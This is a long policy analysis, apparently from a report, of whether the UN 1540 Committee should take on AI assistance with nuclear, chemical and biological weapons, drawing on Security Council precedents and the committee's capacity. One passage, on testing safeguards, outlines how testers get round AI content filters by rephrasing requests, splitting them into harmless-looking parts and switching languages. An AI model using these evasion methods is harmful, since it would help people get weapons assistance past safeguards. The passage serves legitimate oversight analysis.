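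The dispute over groups had little to do with technology, but the same draft covered both, so a government unhappy about either could hold up the whole text. Similarly, if members negotiated AI provisions together with the 1540 Committee's budget, experts or mandate, an old dispute about the experts could delay new rules on AI. A separate resolution would avoid some of these disputes, though its sponsors would have less previously agreed wording to build on.

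### The Al-Qaida and Taliban sanctions: first a split, then a wider mandate

In Resolution 1267 (1999) the Council imposed sanctions on the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, for sheltering Osama bin Laden. It soon extended the sanctions to bin Laden and Al-Qaida. For about a decade one committee kept both groups on a single list, and states had to freeze the assets of everyone on it.

By 2011 the Afghan government wanted to negotiate with members of the Taliban, which was hard while the UN treated the Taliban and Al-Qaida as one threat. On 17 June the Council adopted two resolutions. Resolution 1988 created a separate committee and list for the Taliban, and Resolution 1989 limited the existing committee to Al-Qaida. Within a month the new committee had removed 14 people from the Taliban list, some of whom belonged to the Afghan government's peace council.

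The Council went from one committee to two but kept a single monitoring team to serve both. The team had eight experts when the Council created it in 2004 and later grew to ten. The Council could do something similar for AI, because creating a new committee doesn't require creating a new team of experts, though people tend to treat the two as one decision. It could adopt a separate resolution on AI, with its own committee, and still have the 1540 experts do some of the work. They would need colleagues who understood AI, but governments would deal with only one team.

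Four years later the Council widened the Al-Qaida sanctions regime. ISIL had broken with Al-Qaida and become the greater danger, so Resolution 2253 (2015) added ISIL's name to the titles of the committee and the sanctions list, and focused more on how the group raised money. The legal change was smaller than it looked, because ISIL had been on the list since 2004 under an earlier name, as Al-Qaida's branch in Iraq, and states already knew how to freeze assets and stop travel.

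Cooperation with these sanctions had suffered for a different reason, which was concern about the rights of the people listed. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the EU measure freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the list, because it violated his rights to a defence and to judicial protection. The Council responded in 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list, and it strengthened the office in 2011. People on the new Taliban list could not use it, so the split left two groups under very similar sanctions with different ways to challenge them.

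### How closely the AI case matches

The AI case resembles each precedent in some respects and differs in others that may matter more.

| Feature of the AI case | Closest precedent | Route it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The same weapons and the same kinds of people | ISIL added to the Al-Qaida list, 2015 | Extend Resolution 1540 |
| A new means of help | Later work of the Counter-Terrorism Committee | Extend Resolution 1540, perhaps beginning with guidance |
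| A different industry to regulate | Exporters in 2004, airlines in 2014–2017 | Either |
| AI systems that escape human control | Suppliers without terrorist aims, 2004 | A separate resolution |
| Companies based in states with a veto | No close match | Unclear |

A terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a toxin wants the same kind of weapon that the Council had in mind when it adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004. Such terrorists and their weapons therefore fit that mandate better than Khan's customers fit the counter-terrorism mandate. If the Council followed its past practice, it would treat AI assistance much as it treated terrorists' use of drones or online payments, as a new method within an existing threat.

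The Council does not always create a new committee when it regulates a new industry. It did so in 2004, when it needed rules for laboratories, exporters and shippers, but the airline rules show that it can also regulate an unfamiliar industry through an existing committee. The choice seems to depend on whether the industry's part in the threat falls within that committee's subject. By that test, a duty on AI companies to prevent their systems from helping with weapons of mass destruction belongs with the 1540 Committee.

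Datan notes that Resolution 1373, adopted in 2001, drew on the text of a recent treaty against financing terrorism, which gave it a legitimacy that Resolution 1540 lacked. States have not concluded a treaty on AI assistance with weapons, so the Council would again have to write the rules itself, whether it extended Resolution 1540 or adopted a separate resolution.

Three precedents are too few to show which route works better. They are also not independent, since all three grew out of the Council's response to Al-Qaida, and the British modelled their proposed committee on the Counter-Terrorism Committee. Nobody can know whether the Counter-Terrorism Committee would have done the 1540 Committee's work better or worse. The cases are mainly useful as counterexamples to the claims that a new threat always needs a new committee and that an existing committee can always take on more work easily.

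These precedents include only cases in which the Council adopted a resolution. Proposals that diplomats dropped in private leave few records, so the precedents make agreement look easier than it is. The Council adopted all of these resolutions unanimously, and no permanent member wanted to protect Al-Qaida or ISIL. The United States and China, however, have reasons to protect their AI companies from Council rules.

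## What can the 1540 Committee do, and what expertise does it lack?

The 1540 Committee could review national laws on AI assistance much as it already reviews laws on weapons and exports. It could not judge whether an AI company's safeguards work, or test how much a model helps a weapon maker. It has no right to see the models, and its Group of Experts had only six people for nine posts in March 2026. National authorities would have to do most of the technical work whichever route the Council chose, which weakens the Committee's lack of expertise as an objection to extending Resolution 1540. The objection is more serious in biology, where the evidence of AI assistance is strongest and the international bodies that could help are smallest.

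### What the figures measure

The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (6 August 2025) gives the fullest recent count. The table adds later or separate figures where they exist.

| Record | Latest figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First national reports | 185 of 193 states | March 2026 | Whether a state has ever reported |
| All national reports | 539 | August 2025 | First reports plus later additions |
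| 1540 matrices | Entries in 56% of fields | Late 2022 | How much of the table contains any information, across all states |
| National contacts | 157 states | March 2026 | Whether a state has named an official |
| Voluntary action plans | 48 plans from 39 states | August 2025 | Whether a state has set out what it intends to do |
| Requests for a match with a helper | 33 requests from 24 states | June 2025 | Declared need for outside help |
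| Requests for the Committee's own help | 11 states | August 2025 | Need for help in writing reports or action plans |

The number of first reports is high, but it has stopped growing. In June 2024 the Committee wrote to the eight states that had never reported, and its chair met with several of them that year. None of the eight had sent a report by March 2026.

The 539 reports average fewer than three per reporting state over two decades. Between the chair's briefings of March 2024 and August 2025, only two states sent additional information. An AI obligation that depended on prompt reports, such as incident warnings, would need another channel.

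The Stimson Center pointed out in a 2024 commentary that the matrix figure counts filled fields and does not reflect how comprehensive or effective the measures are. A state can fill a field by citing a weak law. The figure had risen by about 6 per cent since the previous measurement in 2016, or at most one percentage point a year.

A named national contact may not be much help either. The Stimson Center describes a survey that reached 105 of the 123 contacts in place in 2020. Only 34 replied, and many of them had trouble with reporting and were unclear about their role. The survey is old, and the Committee has since resumed its training courses for contacts, so the situation may have improved.

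### From a national report to an offer of help

The Committee's ordinary work follows a cycle:

1. A government sends the Committee a first report, or later an update, on its laws and how it enforces them.
2. The Group of Experts drafts entries for the state's matrix, and the Committee approves them.
3. The government looks at the gaps and decides which to close. It may write a voluntary action plan.
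4. If it needs help, it sends the Committee a request on a standard form.
5. The Committee passes the request to states and organisations that have offered help of that kind, and one of them may agree to run a project.
6. The Committee reviews the state of all open requests, under its 2026 programme every six months.

A government can stop at any point in implementing the resolution, and the Committee's experts can do little to get it to continue. According to the Stimson Center, they have no agreed mandate to approach a state unprompted, and they may not directly suggest how a particular state should carry out the resolution. Every duty formally has equal weight, so the Committee cannot rank them by risk. If duties on AI were added, the experts could not tell a government with a large AI company on its territory that regulating the company was more urgent than buying another border scanner.

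Costa Rica is an example of the cycle working well. A regional counter-terrorism body ran a first workshop there in August 2025 to prepare a national action plan. UNODA reports that at the second, a German-funded workshop in April 2026, more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions worked on turning priorities into specific measures. Eight months after the first workshop, Costa Rica was still developing its plan, and any new laws would come later.

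Matching requests for help with offers is the weakest step. The Stimson Center found that states have difficulty getting technical help this way, despite efforts to simplify the process. The 1540 Committee received four requests for a match in 2024 and none in the first seven months of 2025. In 2024 it asked every UN member and 39 organisations to update their offers of help, but only two states and one organisation did.

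Few of the existing offers of assistance were probably written with AI in mind. A government that wanted help with a law on AI assistance would need a provider that had drafted one, and few have. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) might be a practical place to start, because it says it has been an official provider of assistance under Resolution 1540 since 2019 (UNOCT, 2025).

### Which parts suit AI

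The 1540 Committee's expertise in criminal law is the easiest to apply to AI. An expert who can tell whether a statute forbids helping a terrorist to get a nerve agent can also tell whether its wording covers help given through a chatbot, without knowing how the chatbot works. The Committee has agreed on a pilot project to give states examples of laws from different regions and legal systems. Adding a few clauses on digital help to these examples would take little work.

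Export licensing also fits, at least for model weights and other technology that a state has listed, and the 1540 Committee can build on its existing guide to export controls. At a forum in Manila in March 2026, Japanese and Philippine participants from government and industry discussed how AI, semiconductors and biotechnology cross borders in intangible form. According to UNODA, officials there repeatedly said that licensing procedures and control lists are no longer enough to judge an export control system, and that early detection of risks and companies' internal procedures matter as much.

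The Committee's experts have some contact with private companies. In March 2026 they met the head of trade law at the delivery group DHL, who explained how it screens shipments, customers and suppliers and audits its own controls. An AI company could similarly explain how it checks the users of a biological design tool.

DHL's example applies only partly to AI companies. DHL can check a customer's name against a sanctions list, but an AI company must judge from a few lines of text whether a stranger is studying for an exam or planning an attack. DHL also explained its methods voluntarily. The experts had no power to inspect its warehouses and would have no power to inspect an AI model.

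Oversight of model developers is the task furthest from the Committee's usual work. In most governments it would fall to a technology or science ministry or a specialised institute, while the Committee deals mostly with diplomats. UNODA's June 2026 newsletter listed new and updated contacts, and nearly all those with a stated job worked in foreign ministries, missions to the UN or defence ministries. None came from a technology ministry. The list covers only one quarter, and a good contact can bring in colleagues, as Costa Rica's did. But an AI mandate would work better if each state with a significant AI developer named a second contact who deals with such companies.

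There are few such states, but the Committee designed its cycle for nearly 200 governments, many of which lack lawyers and customs officers. A duty to supervise the developers of the most capable models would fall mainly on the United States and China, and neither needs UN training to carry it out. For most other countries, the useful parts would be the criminal law and perhaps rules for local firms that host or resell someone else's model.

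The review cycle is also slow, with comprehensive reviews about five years apart, and some of the material is much older. Liberia, now an elected member of the Council, sent its last national report in 2013. Such a record is still useful for most laws because they change slowly, but a company can change its safeguards within hours, so a detailed entry on them would soon be out of date.

### The Group of Experts

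The Secretary-General appoints the experts in consultation with the Committee. Many Council members said in March 2026 that the three vacancies should be filled, but the Committee was still considering them that month, according to Security Council Report, so the delay was at least partly political.

The Group's expertise is in the fields covered by the 2004 resolution, as its coordinator's career illustrates. Luiz Carlos de Faria, whom the Secretary-General appointed coordinator in January 2026, worked in the Brazilian navy's nuclear programme and coordinated export controls on nuclear items. He was later a nuclear safeguards inspector, and he managed a branch of the inspectorate at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). This work prepared him very well to judge how a state secures uranium or licenses exports of valves. UNODA's account of his career includes no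 work on AI, and there was no reason to require any when he joined the Group in 2024.

The quickest remedy would be to give one of the three vacant posts to someone who understands AI products and the law around them. This would probably not need a new resolution, but it would leave a Group that is already short of people with one fewer place for a biologist or a customs specialist. Recruitment could also be hard, because AI companies pay people with these skills far more than the UN does, and a candidate would need the approval of governments that disagree about AI.

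A change of Secretary-General could slow appointments further. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Council had not agreed on a successor after eight rounds of voting. Officials were preparing for an acting chief or an extension of his term. Whoever takes over will also face funding cuts.

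### Too little money and no chair

Those cuts already affect the Committee. Laura Navalta of the British mission told UNODA that the 2026 programme had to allow extra time for translation because the UN had reduced its staff. The Committee's fifteen member governments are unlikely to approve a document that some of them cannot read in their working language. An AI guide or a new set of matrix questions would also have to wait for translation.

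Much of the Committee's practical work depends on donations. UNODA manages a trust fund, created with the encouragement of the Council's 2011 resolution, that pays for workshops, training and some of the experts' travel. Spain, for example, supported the recent update of the online course. UN bodies meeting in March 2026 to discuss sharing costs described funding as increasingly constrained and competitive. A donor interested in AI could therefore start a series of workshops fairly quickly, but they would end when the donor lost interest.

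The Committee also had no chair from January until at least mid-August 2026. Elected members usually chair the Council's committees, and all fifteen members treat the list of chairs as a package. Western members insisted that the list include the Iran sanctions committee, but Russia and China, which say that committee no longer has any legal basis, would not accept this. Security Council Report's *A Second Year of Delays in the Allocation of Subsidiary Body Chairs* (2026) calls the gap the longest since the Council began recording these appointments in a presidential note in 1979. Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026) reported that the dispute was still unresolved on 19 August.

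The country that holds the Council's monthly presidency stands in for the missing chairs, but it carries out only selected urgent duties. It has its own work to do, and some members apparently think that running the committees normally would reduce the pressure to agree on chairs. The 1540 Committee has coped better than some others, since it adopted its programme of work and delivered its annual briefing. But because the chair changes every month, no one chair can spend half a year persuading reluctant members to take up AI.

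### Three tasks that need different people

Proposals for international oversight of AI often run together three tasks that need different skills and very different access.

| Task | Skill needed | Access needed | Who could best do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing national laws | Lawyers who understand AI products | Published laws and national reports | The UN committee |
| Judging whether a safeguard works | Testers who try to defeat it, and scientists who recognise a dangerous answer | The product in use, its filter settings and records of blocked requests | National regulators or institutes |
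| Testing a model for dangerous capability | Biologists, chemists and machine-learning engineers | A version with safeguards off, computing power and sometimes a laboratory | Developers and national institutes |

A UN committee would have to review national laws itself, because no other body has the standing to compare all states' laws against a Council resolution. It could do so with the current experts and one or two more. They would need to know, for example, that a law applying only to companies that "sell" AI might not cover a developer that gives its model away.

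Testers have to attack a safeguard to judge whether it works. If a company said that its filter blocked requests for help with dangerous pathogens, testers would rephrase the requests, split them into harmless-looking parts and try them in other languages. A biologist would then have to decide whether the answers that got through were useful. The testers would have to repeat the tests whenever the company changed the model or the filter. The 1540 Committee cannot require a company to cooperate with this testing or fine it for refusing, as a national regulator can.

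Capability testing is harder still. Even the eight-week laboratory trial of novices in 2025 was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Most tests use written questions or expert judges, which makes them cheaper but less like what an attacker would do. Testers need a model that will answer dangerous questions, and their results may show an attacker which model to misuse and how. The Committee is poorly suited to keeping such results secret because it has fifteen member governments and its membership changes.

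A committee limited to reading laws would have to take governments' word for everything else. A state could pass an impressive law, appoint a tester with no staff and still get a good entry in its matrix. This is a real weakness, but Resolution 1540 already has it, since the Committee does not check whether laboratories are physically secure.

The Committee could reduce the problem by asking about procedure, such as who tests the safeguards, whether the company pays the testers, how soon they test again after a major update, and what happened the last time a safeguard failed. Someone without access to the model can usually tell a serious answer from an empty one.

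Peer reviews might go a little further. In these, officials from two or more states voluntarily compare how they carry out Resolution 1540. Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan held one in 2017, and the 1540 Committee registered two new ones between March 2024 and August 2025. Governments with their own AI institutes could compare testing methods in the same way and publish the methods without the results. But states choose their own partners, so the United States and China are unlikely to review each other.

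### Where outside help could come from

Two 2026 studies found that the Security Council as a whole is not ready for AI. In March, Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) described a growing gap between the speed of technological change and the Council's adaptation, which it attributed to divisions among members, especially the permanent ones. It recommended an informal expert group on technology, and the Council had one by November. It also recommended that UN staff keep a running record of the language on technology that members had already agreed, which would help anyone drafting an AI text.

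In its September study, the Center on International Cooperation listed the Security Council's lack of structured access to technical expertise as the first of five gaps. It found that other parts of the UN are setting up scientific panels and reporting systems on AI, but that the Council has no systematic way to use them. The Center proposed regular briefings on AI and more use of the Council's existing expert groups.

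Both studies are mainly about AI in war, cyberattacks and disinformation, so their conclusions apply only partly to weapons of mass destruction. One of the five gaps, the difficulty of identifying who is responsible for an AI-enabled attack, hardly affects the 1540 Committee because it does not investigate attacks. The gap in expertise does affect the Committee, and several outside bodies could partly fill that gap.

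The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 for the non-military domain. The Panel has 40 members and summarises existing research for governments. It could give the Committee an overview of what models can do, to help it decide what to ask states about. But the Panel does not test models, and some governments might argue that weapons of any kind are outside its remit.

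The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), in Geneva, has a centre on AI and is used to explaining technical subjects to diplomats. It would be well suited to train the 1540 experts or help write a guide. Like the scientific panel, it has no right to examine a company's products. The universities in the 1540 TechHorizon project don't have that right either. UNODA says the project brings together specialists in AI, export control and the risks of nuclear, chemical and biological materials. This is the right mix of expertise for reviewing laws, but the specialists all work in Britain.

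National AI security institutes come closest to having the skills needed for the two technical tasks. The British institute and its American counterpart have tested unreleased models under agreements with developers, including for whether the models could help with biological and chemical weapons. But the institutes work for their own governments, so China and Russia would have little reason to accept a British finding that an American model was safe or that a Chinese one was dangerous. Much of the underlying evidence is also secret. The institutes could more easily share their testing methods with the Committee than their findings about particular models.

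For chemical weapons, the OPCW has inspectors, its own laboratory and scientific advisers who have studied AI. Its chemists could tell a national tester whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work. The OPCW and the 1540 system already cooperate. In March 2026, for instance, UNODA's Africa coordinator for Resolution 1540 took part in an OPCW training course in Uganda on illicit transfers of chemicals.

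Nothing comparable exists for biology. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no laboratory, and its Implementation Support Unit has had only three or four staff. They can organise meetings and help states with their reports, but they could not also advise on dozens of AI models. National institutes and developers would have to provide nearly all the biological expertise, although their work is what an international committee would most want checked independently.

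C4ISRNET's *Leaders wrestle with a potent mix* (2024) reported that representatives of five disarmament agencies met in October 2024 to discuss how AI, drones and other new technologies were affecting their work. The 1540 Committee could invite such agencies, and the AI institutes, to brief it once or twice a year at almost no cost. Any one member could block this, as with most of what the Committee does.

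### Would a new committee do better?

A clear advantage of a new committee is that it could recruit AI specialists from the start, without giving up a post meant for a nuclear engineer. The Council could also choose the number of experts to suit the work, instead of adding AI to the duties of a Group of Experts with a third of its posts vacant.

In most other respects, a committee devoted to AI would face the same limits. If the Council followed the 1540 model, the Secretary-General would appoint the experts, and the same fifteen governments would have a say in the choice. The General Assembly would pay for them out of the same shrinking budget. AI companies and national institutes are already competing to hire the few specialists who could judge a safeguard or test a model. Some specialists might prefer to work for such a committee, but probably not enough to accept a lower salary.

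A new committee would also need a chair. Security Council members currently agree on committee chairs as a package, and they failed to do so for most of 2026. A dispute over Iran could therefore leave the AI committee without a chair from the start.

A new committee's experts might also be less secure than those of the 1540 Committee, whose mandate runs until November 2032. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the panel of experts on Iran sanctions (Kenyon 2026, *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*). Russia had ended the North Korea panel with a veto in 2024, after the panel's experts documented Russian violations. If the new committee's experts needed their mandate renewed every year, they could expect a similar veto after reporting that an American or Chinese company had weak safeguards.

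Sponsors of a separate resolution could protect its experts by giving them a long first mandate and limiting them to reviewing laws. The experts would then need roughly the same skills that the 1540 Committee could get by filling its vacancies. If the sponsors also wanted the experts to examine AI models, they would have to secure access from the companies' home governments. If a government refused, neither a new committee nor the 1540 Committee could solve the problem by hiring.

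## Would adding AI stretch the mandate or endanger the agreement behind Resolution 1540?

A duty to prevent AI help with biological weapons would stay within the purpose that states accepted in 2004, but a duty covering AI-guided conventional drones would go beyond it. Neither would much endanger the 2004 duties, because they remain in force unless the Council votes to change them. The 1540 Committee is more exposed, because any member can stall its work and any permanent member could end it by vetoing its renewal in 2032.

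### What states objected to in 2004

Resolution 1540 passed unanimously, but many governments had misgivings that would also apply to AI, and Pakistan had the most. According to the UN Security Council's record of the open debate on 22 April 2004, Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, doubted that the Council had the right to prescribe laws to UN members, and did not think the threat was imminent enough to justify acting under Chapter VII. He noted that a resolution aimed at non-State actors put its obligations on states. He also found the definitions "entirely unclear" and asked who would judge whether a missile was designed to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

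Pakistan also objected to a clause that let the Council take further decisions, because the Council could use it to extend the resolution beyond non-State actors. The clause stayed in as paragraph 11, and sponsors of a supplementary resolution on AI would rely on it. That is roughly what Pakistan feared, but a text limited to non-State actors would respect the boundary Pakistan wanted to protect.

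India, which was not on the Council, complained that the Council was both defining the rules and monitoring them, and asked who would monitor the monitors. It also warned that states could interpret familiar arms control categories differently when these were applied in new areas without well-established definitions. South Africa expected the resolution to affect hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics, because many of the relevant materials have ordinary uses.

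Several governments that supported the draft accepted the Council's law-making only as an exception. Algeria said that the Charter did not authorise the Council to legislate for everyone, but that the threat was urgent and no binding standards existed. New Zealand called the draft a stopgap and wanted work on a treaty to start at once.

The sponsors answered the main objections with a mixture of new wording and spoken promises.

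| Objection | Assurance | Written into the resolution? | Has it held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Council is writing laws for sovereign states | Each state chooses its own measures | Yes, in paragraph 2 | Yes |
| The resolution could override treaties, or bind states to treaties they never joined | Existing treaty rights and duties do not change | Yes, in paragraph 5 and the preamble | Yes |
| Some states could use Chapter VII to justify force | Enforcement would need a new Council decision | No, the sponsors said so in the debate | Yes |
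| The committee could harass countries | It would decide by consensus | No, the sponsors said so in the debate | Yes |
| The committee needs an end date | It would last no longer than two years | Yes, in paragraph 4 | No |

The Philippines' ambassador said that his country accepted several of the assurances as "articles of faith". Pakistan wanted more of them in writing and got some. According to the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), the record of the vote, Akram said that three revisions had allowed Pakistan to support the text. In one, the sponsors added the word "henceforth" to show that the resolution did not apply to past events, which included Khan's sales.

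The sponsors were also in a hurry. The Arms Control Association reported that US officials wanted the vote before May, when Pakistan was due to take over the Council's presidency. The unanimous vote therefore shows that every Council member was willing to accept the resolution, but it is weaker evidence of how many governments liked it.

The two-year limit is the promise that has held up worst, since the Committee's mandate now covers more than 28 years. The Council voted for every extension, so the Committee has not exceeded its authority. But a government that remembers the 2004 limit has some reason to doubt a promise that new work on AI would be small or temporary. Pakistan also hoped that treaties would soon relieve the Council of its "exceptional responsibilities". States adopted a convention on nuclear terrorism in 2005, but no treaty has replaced Resolution 1540.

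The consensus rule has the opposite problem, because it has held so well that a single member can block almost anything the Committee tries to do. France told the Council at the vote that unanimous decisions were the best guarantee states had of a dispassionate committee. If sponsors of an AI text let the Committee decide by majority, even if only on AI, they would withdraw one of the assurances that made Resolution 1540 acceptable.

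### What members disputed in 2016 and 2022

The Committee's mandate ran until April 2021, so the Council did not have to renew it in 2016. If members had failed to agree on Resolution 2325, the Committee would have carried on as before.

In February 2022, with the mandate running out, the Council extended it by nine months. The United Nations reported that members debated the technical nature of even this short renewal. Russia, which held the presidency that month, wanted the future mandate to be based "only on elements of previous specialized resolutions" that had proved useful, according to the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* (2022). It also warned against turning the Committee into "an invigilator, controller or judge".

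The main negotiations lasted about two weeks in November. According to Security Council Report, Mexico revised its draft three times, then put it under a silence procedure, in which a text goes forward unless a member objects by a deadline. Russia objected to the annex on the experts' role and to the paragraph on women's participation. Mexico replaced the annex with an instruction to the Committee to review its own guidelines on the experts, but Russia still disliked the paragraph on women and submitted a rival draft. Russia withdrew that draft only after Mexico moved the paragraph to the preamble. The Council voted on 30 November, the day the mandate was due to expire.

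Members had meanwhile spent more than two months arguing over the report of the comprehensive review. They disagreed about how to refer to new and emerging technologies, how closely the Committee should work with the Council's counter-terrorism bodies, and how to deal with proliferation financing. They settled on fairly general recommendations a day before the vote.

Like Russia, China opposed major changes to the Committee's mandate or working methods, and India agreed with both that the Committee should settle the experts' role internally. The United States wanted the opposite, having argued in May that no other Council body made its experts seek approval for every action.

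Both drafts would have left the 2004 duties unchanged. In 2022 members lost most of what they had tried to add, which is a warning for anyone who wants to add AI. But Russia's position leaves more room than its tone suggests. Its rival draft would have kept the tasks in Resolution 2325, including taking note of how non-State actors use rapid advances in science. By Russia's standard, the Committee may discuss AI but should not acquire new functions.

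### Who has raised AI at the Committee's briefings

Some Council members have begun to mention AI when they comment on the Committee's work at its chair's briefings. Mohamed Abushahab, the deputy ambassador of the United Arab Emirates, did so in 2023. The remarks from August 2025 come from *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, a United Nations press summary that paraphrases the speakers.

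| State | Briefing | Named AI as a risk? | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 2023 | Yes | Governments and technology companies should develop safeguards and monitoring together |
| Algeria | 2025 | Yes | A balance between peaceful uses and preventing misuse |
| South Korea | 2025 | No, it spoke of emerging technology | The Committee should consider whether the 1540 matrix, last revised in 2017, keeps up |
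| China | 2025 | No | An end to restrictions on peaceful technology for developing countries |
| Pakistan | 2025 | No | A UN working group on fair access to technology and on refused exports |
| Russia | 2025 | No | No "digital development and information security" in the Committee's work |

The two states that named AI did not ask the Council to impose new duties. Abushahab thought it important for the Council to stay ahead of the technology, but he asked for cooperation between governments and companies, which needs no resolution. South Korea came closest to proposing something for the Committee to do, but a new matrix template would not bind anyone. In March 2026, members again spoke about rapid technological change in general terms.

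This is weak evidence of how governments would vote. Speakers at a briefing are commenting on a chair's report, so few would use the occasion to propose new law. But a sponsor could not claim to be answering a demand that members had already made at these briefings.

Resistance is easier to document. In 2025, Russia argued that some provisions already put serious obligations on national authorities, and that other countries should not use them as a pretext to interfere. It also said members were artificially introducing topics, including the fight against terrorism. This complaint is odd because in 2004 Russia called terrorism perhaps the primary threat of the time and said the draft resolution was meant above all to keep weapons from terrorists. Russia may have meant joint work with the Council's counter-terrorism bodies, which was also disputed in 2022.

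China and Pakistan are concerned about access. Both want an end to export controls that hamper legitimate trade, and Pakistan told the Council that the groups of countries that coordinate such controls must not become cartels. Requiring states to license exports of AI models would conflict directly with these concerns. Requiring companies to block dangerous requests would conflict with them much less, because a laboratory in Karachi could still use the same model as one in London.

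The United States accused Russia of keeping the Committee's experts away from events on sensitive subjects, including the development of synthetic pathogens, and of objecting when one expert was due to attend a forum on how states carry out the Biological Weapons Convention. If the accusation is right, biological weapons, the subject on which AI assistance matters most, were one of the hardest subjects for the experts to discuss even before anyone had proposed a formal role for the Committee on AI.

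### The argument from mandate creep

Mandate creep is the growth of a body's work beyond what the states that created it agreed to. Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

1. States accepted Resolution 1540 for a limited purpose.
2. Work on AI lies outside that purpose.
3. Governments that think the Committee is exceeding its purpose will cooperate less with it.
4. The lost cooperation would cost more than the work on AI would gain.

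Someone who accepts all four arguments should want to keep AI away from the Committee. Their strength depends on the kind of AI work, so it helps to test them on two proposals. One would require states to make AI companies prevent their systems from helping with biological weapons. The other, from Nicolini, would cover AI-enabled weapons, including armed drones with conventional explosives.

The resolution's purpose was limited, though states disagreed about its limits. Explaining his vote, Akram said the preamble confined the resolution to terrorists and other non-State actors. Spain, a sponsor, had told the open debate that proliferation could not be treated as a problem of non-State actors alone, because states can also spread these weapons. But the sponsors and their critics agreed on which weapons were at issue.

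AI help with a biological weapon fits the resolution's purpose on either view, because the weapon is one of the three types the resolution covers and the user is outside government. Only the source of the help is new. In the open debate, the United States said that the problem was both the weapons and the ability to produce them, and it described a black market in plans and technologies. At the vote, it wanted every state to control nuclear expertise along with material and equipment. Pakistan itself told the Council that biological weapons were the weapons of mass destruction that terrorists were most likely to acquire, and that the technology was evolving rapidly.

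Supervising AI companies would still be a new job for governments, but it could serve the resolution's existing purpose. South Africa's worry about universities and veterinary clinics shows that states knew in 2004 that the resolution would burden respectable institutions. Extending it to AI would add AI companies to that group.

A drone that finds its own target and carries ordinary explosives falls outside Resolution 1540, which covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. Nicolini does not claim otherwise, and expressly avoids treating AI as equivalent to weapons of mass destruction. Nicolini would include such drones because armed groups, the resolution's main concern, can get them much more easily than nuclear or chemical weapons. That is a good reason to regulate drones, but not to do so through Resolution 1540, since armed groups can get rifles even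 more easily and the Council never meant the resolution to cover those.

The claim that governments will cooperate less is the hardest to test. The Committee's recent disputes, such as the 2025 deadlock over its programme of work, arose over export controls and the experts' freedom, not AI. A member already inclined to obstruct the Committee may well use AI as one more reason, without obstructing it much more than before.

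Many of the governments that complained in 2004 about how the Council made Resolution 1540 later sent it reports anyway. Adding a few questions about AI and biological weapons would probably not stop them from reporting.

Drones would be different because many countries make, buy or export armed drones as a normal part of their defence policy, and they would be asked to report on these to a body set up to deal with germs and nerve agents. Some would refuse, and they could then refuse to report on everything else too. In the 2004 debate, when other states wanted more on disarmament, the United Kingdom warned that bringing in too many additional issues would "risk deadlock". That warning applies here too, as conventional drones are much further from the resolution's subject than disarmament is.

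Whether the gains from adding AI would outweigh the drawbacks depends partly on the weapon. The gain could be substantial for biological weapons, because AI assistance is best documented there and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. It would be small for drones, because governments already discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva and the Council can impose arms embargoes on particular conflicts, as it did in Libya. The 1540 Committee's experts on pathogens and reactor parts would also have little to add on drones.

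So the argument is convincing against covering conventional drones but weak against a narrow rule on biological weapons. A critic could cite the survival of a committee that was supposed to last two years as evidence that the narrow rule would lead to the broad one, but the Committee's lifespan has grown much more than its subject matter. In the 2004 debate, Singapore described a man caught in Thailand trying to sell radioactive caesium that could have gone into a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. More than two decades later, the Council still has not added radiological weapons to the three kinds in Resolution 1540, although they are closely related. Each addition requires a new vote, which has strongly limited the resolution's expansion.

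The critic has a better case against reinterpreting the existing resolution. Akram told the Council that only the first five paragraphs created binding obligations, and Pakistan voted for the resolution on that understanding. If the Committee began to read a duty to regulate AI companies into paragraph 3, governments would acquire an obligation that the Council had never voted on. A supplementary resolution would create the duty openly. States outside the Council would still have no vote, but they would know what the Council had decided and when, and they could object beforehand if the sponsors arranged an open debate like the one the Council held in 2004.

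### The argument from reopening the text

People can think that AI belongs under Resolution 1540 and still oppose changing the text because they worry about reopening negotiations. Governments accepted the 2004 text reluctantly and in exchange for particular wording, so once one state proposes a change, others may propose their own. The negotiations could then produce a weaker resolution, or so much ill will that states stop treating the existing one as settled.

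States would make many requests. Pakistan wants its working group on access to technology, China wants fewer restrictions on developing countries, and Russia wants to keep tight control over the experts. Many states without nuclear weapons would like more on disarmament. In 2004 they got only a reference to it in the preamble, because the sponsors wanted to keep the text focused.

This worry is most serious if the Council rewrites the definitions. Pakistan found them unclear, and Peru and South Africa complained that the draft had no specific list of controlled items. A sponsor who proposed adding AI to the definition of related materials could hardly refuse to discuss what else should be in it. Governments that based their export laws on the current wording would have to follow every change.

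A supplementary resolution avoids most of this risk because it leaves the 2004 text in force. If the talks failed, every state would keep the same duties. The Council could weaken those duties only by explicitly deciding to do so, with nine votes and no veto. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all sponsored Resolution 1540, and any one of them could veto such a decision.

The duties also have no end date. In 2004 the Council decided that states "shall" refrain from supporting non-State actors that seek these weapons, as the United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004) reported. The Committee's mandate does have an end date, which the Council extended to 30 November 2032, according to the United Nations (2022). If the Council did not renew it, governments would still have to outlaw help with biological weapons, but nobody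 would keep the matrix, pass on requests for assistance or remind the states that had never reported.

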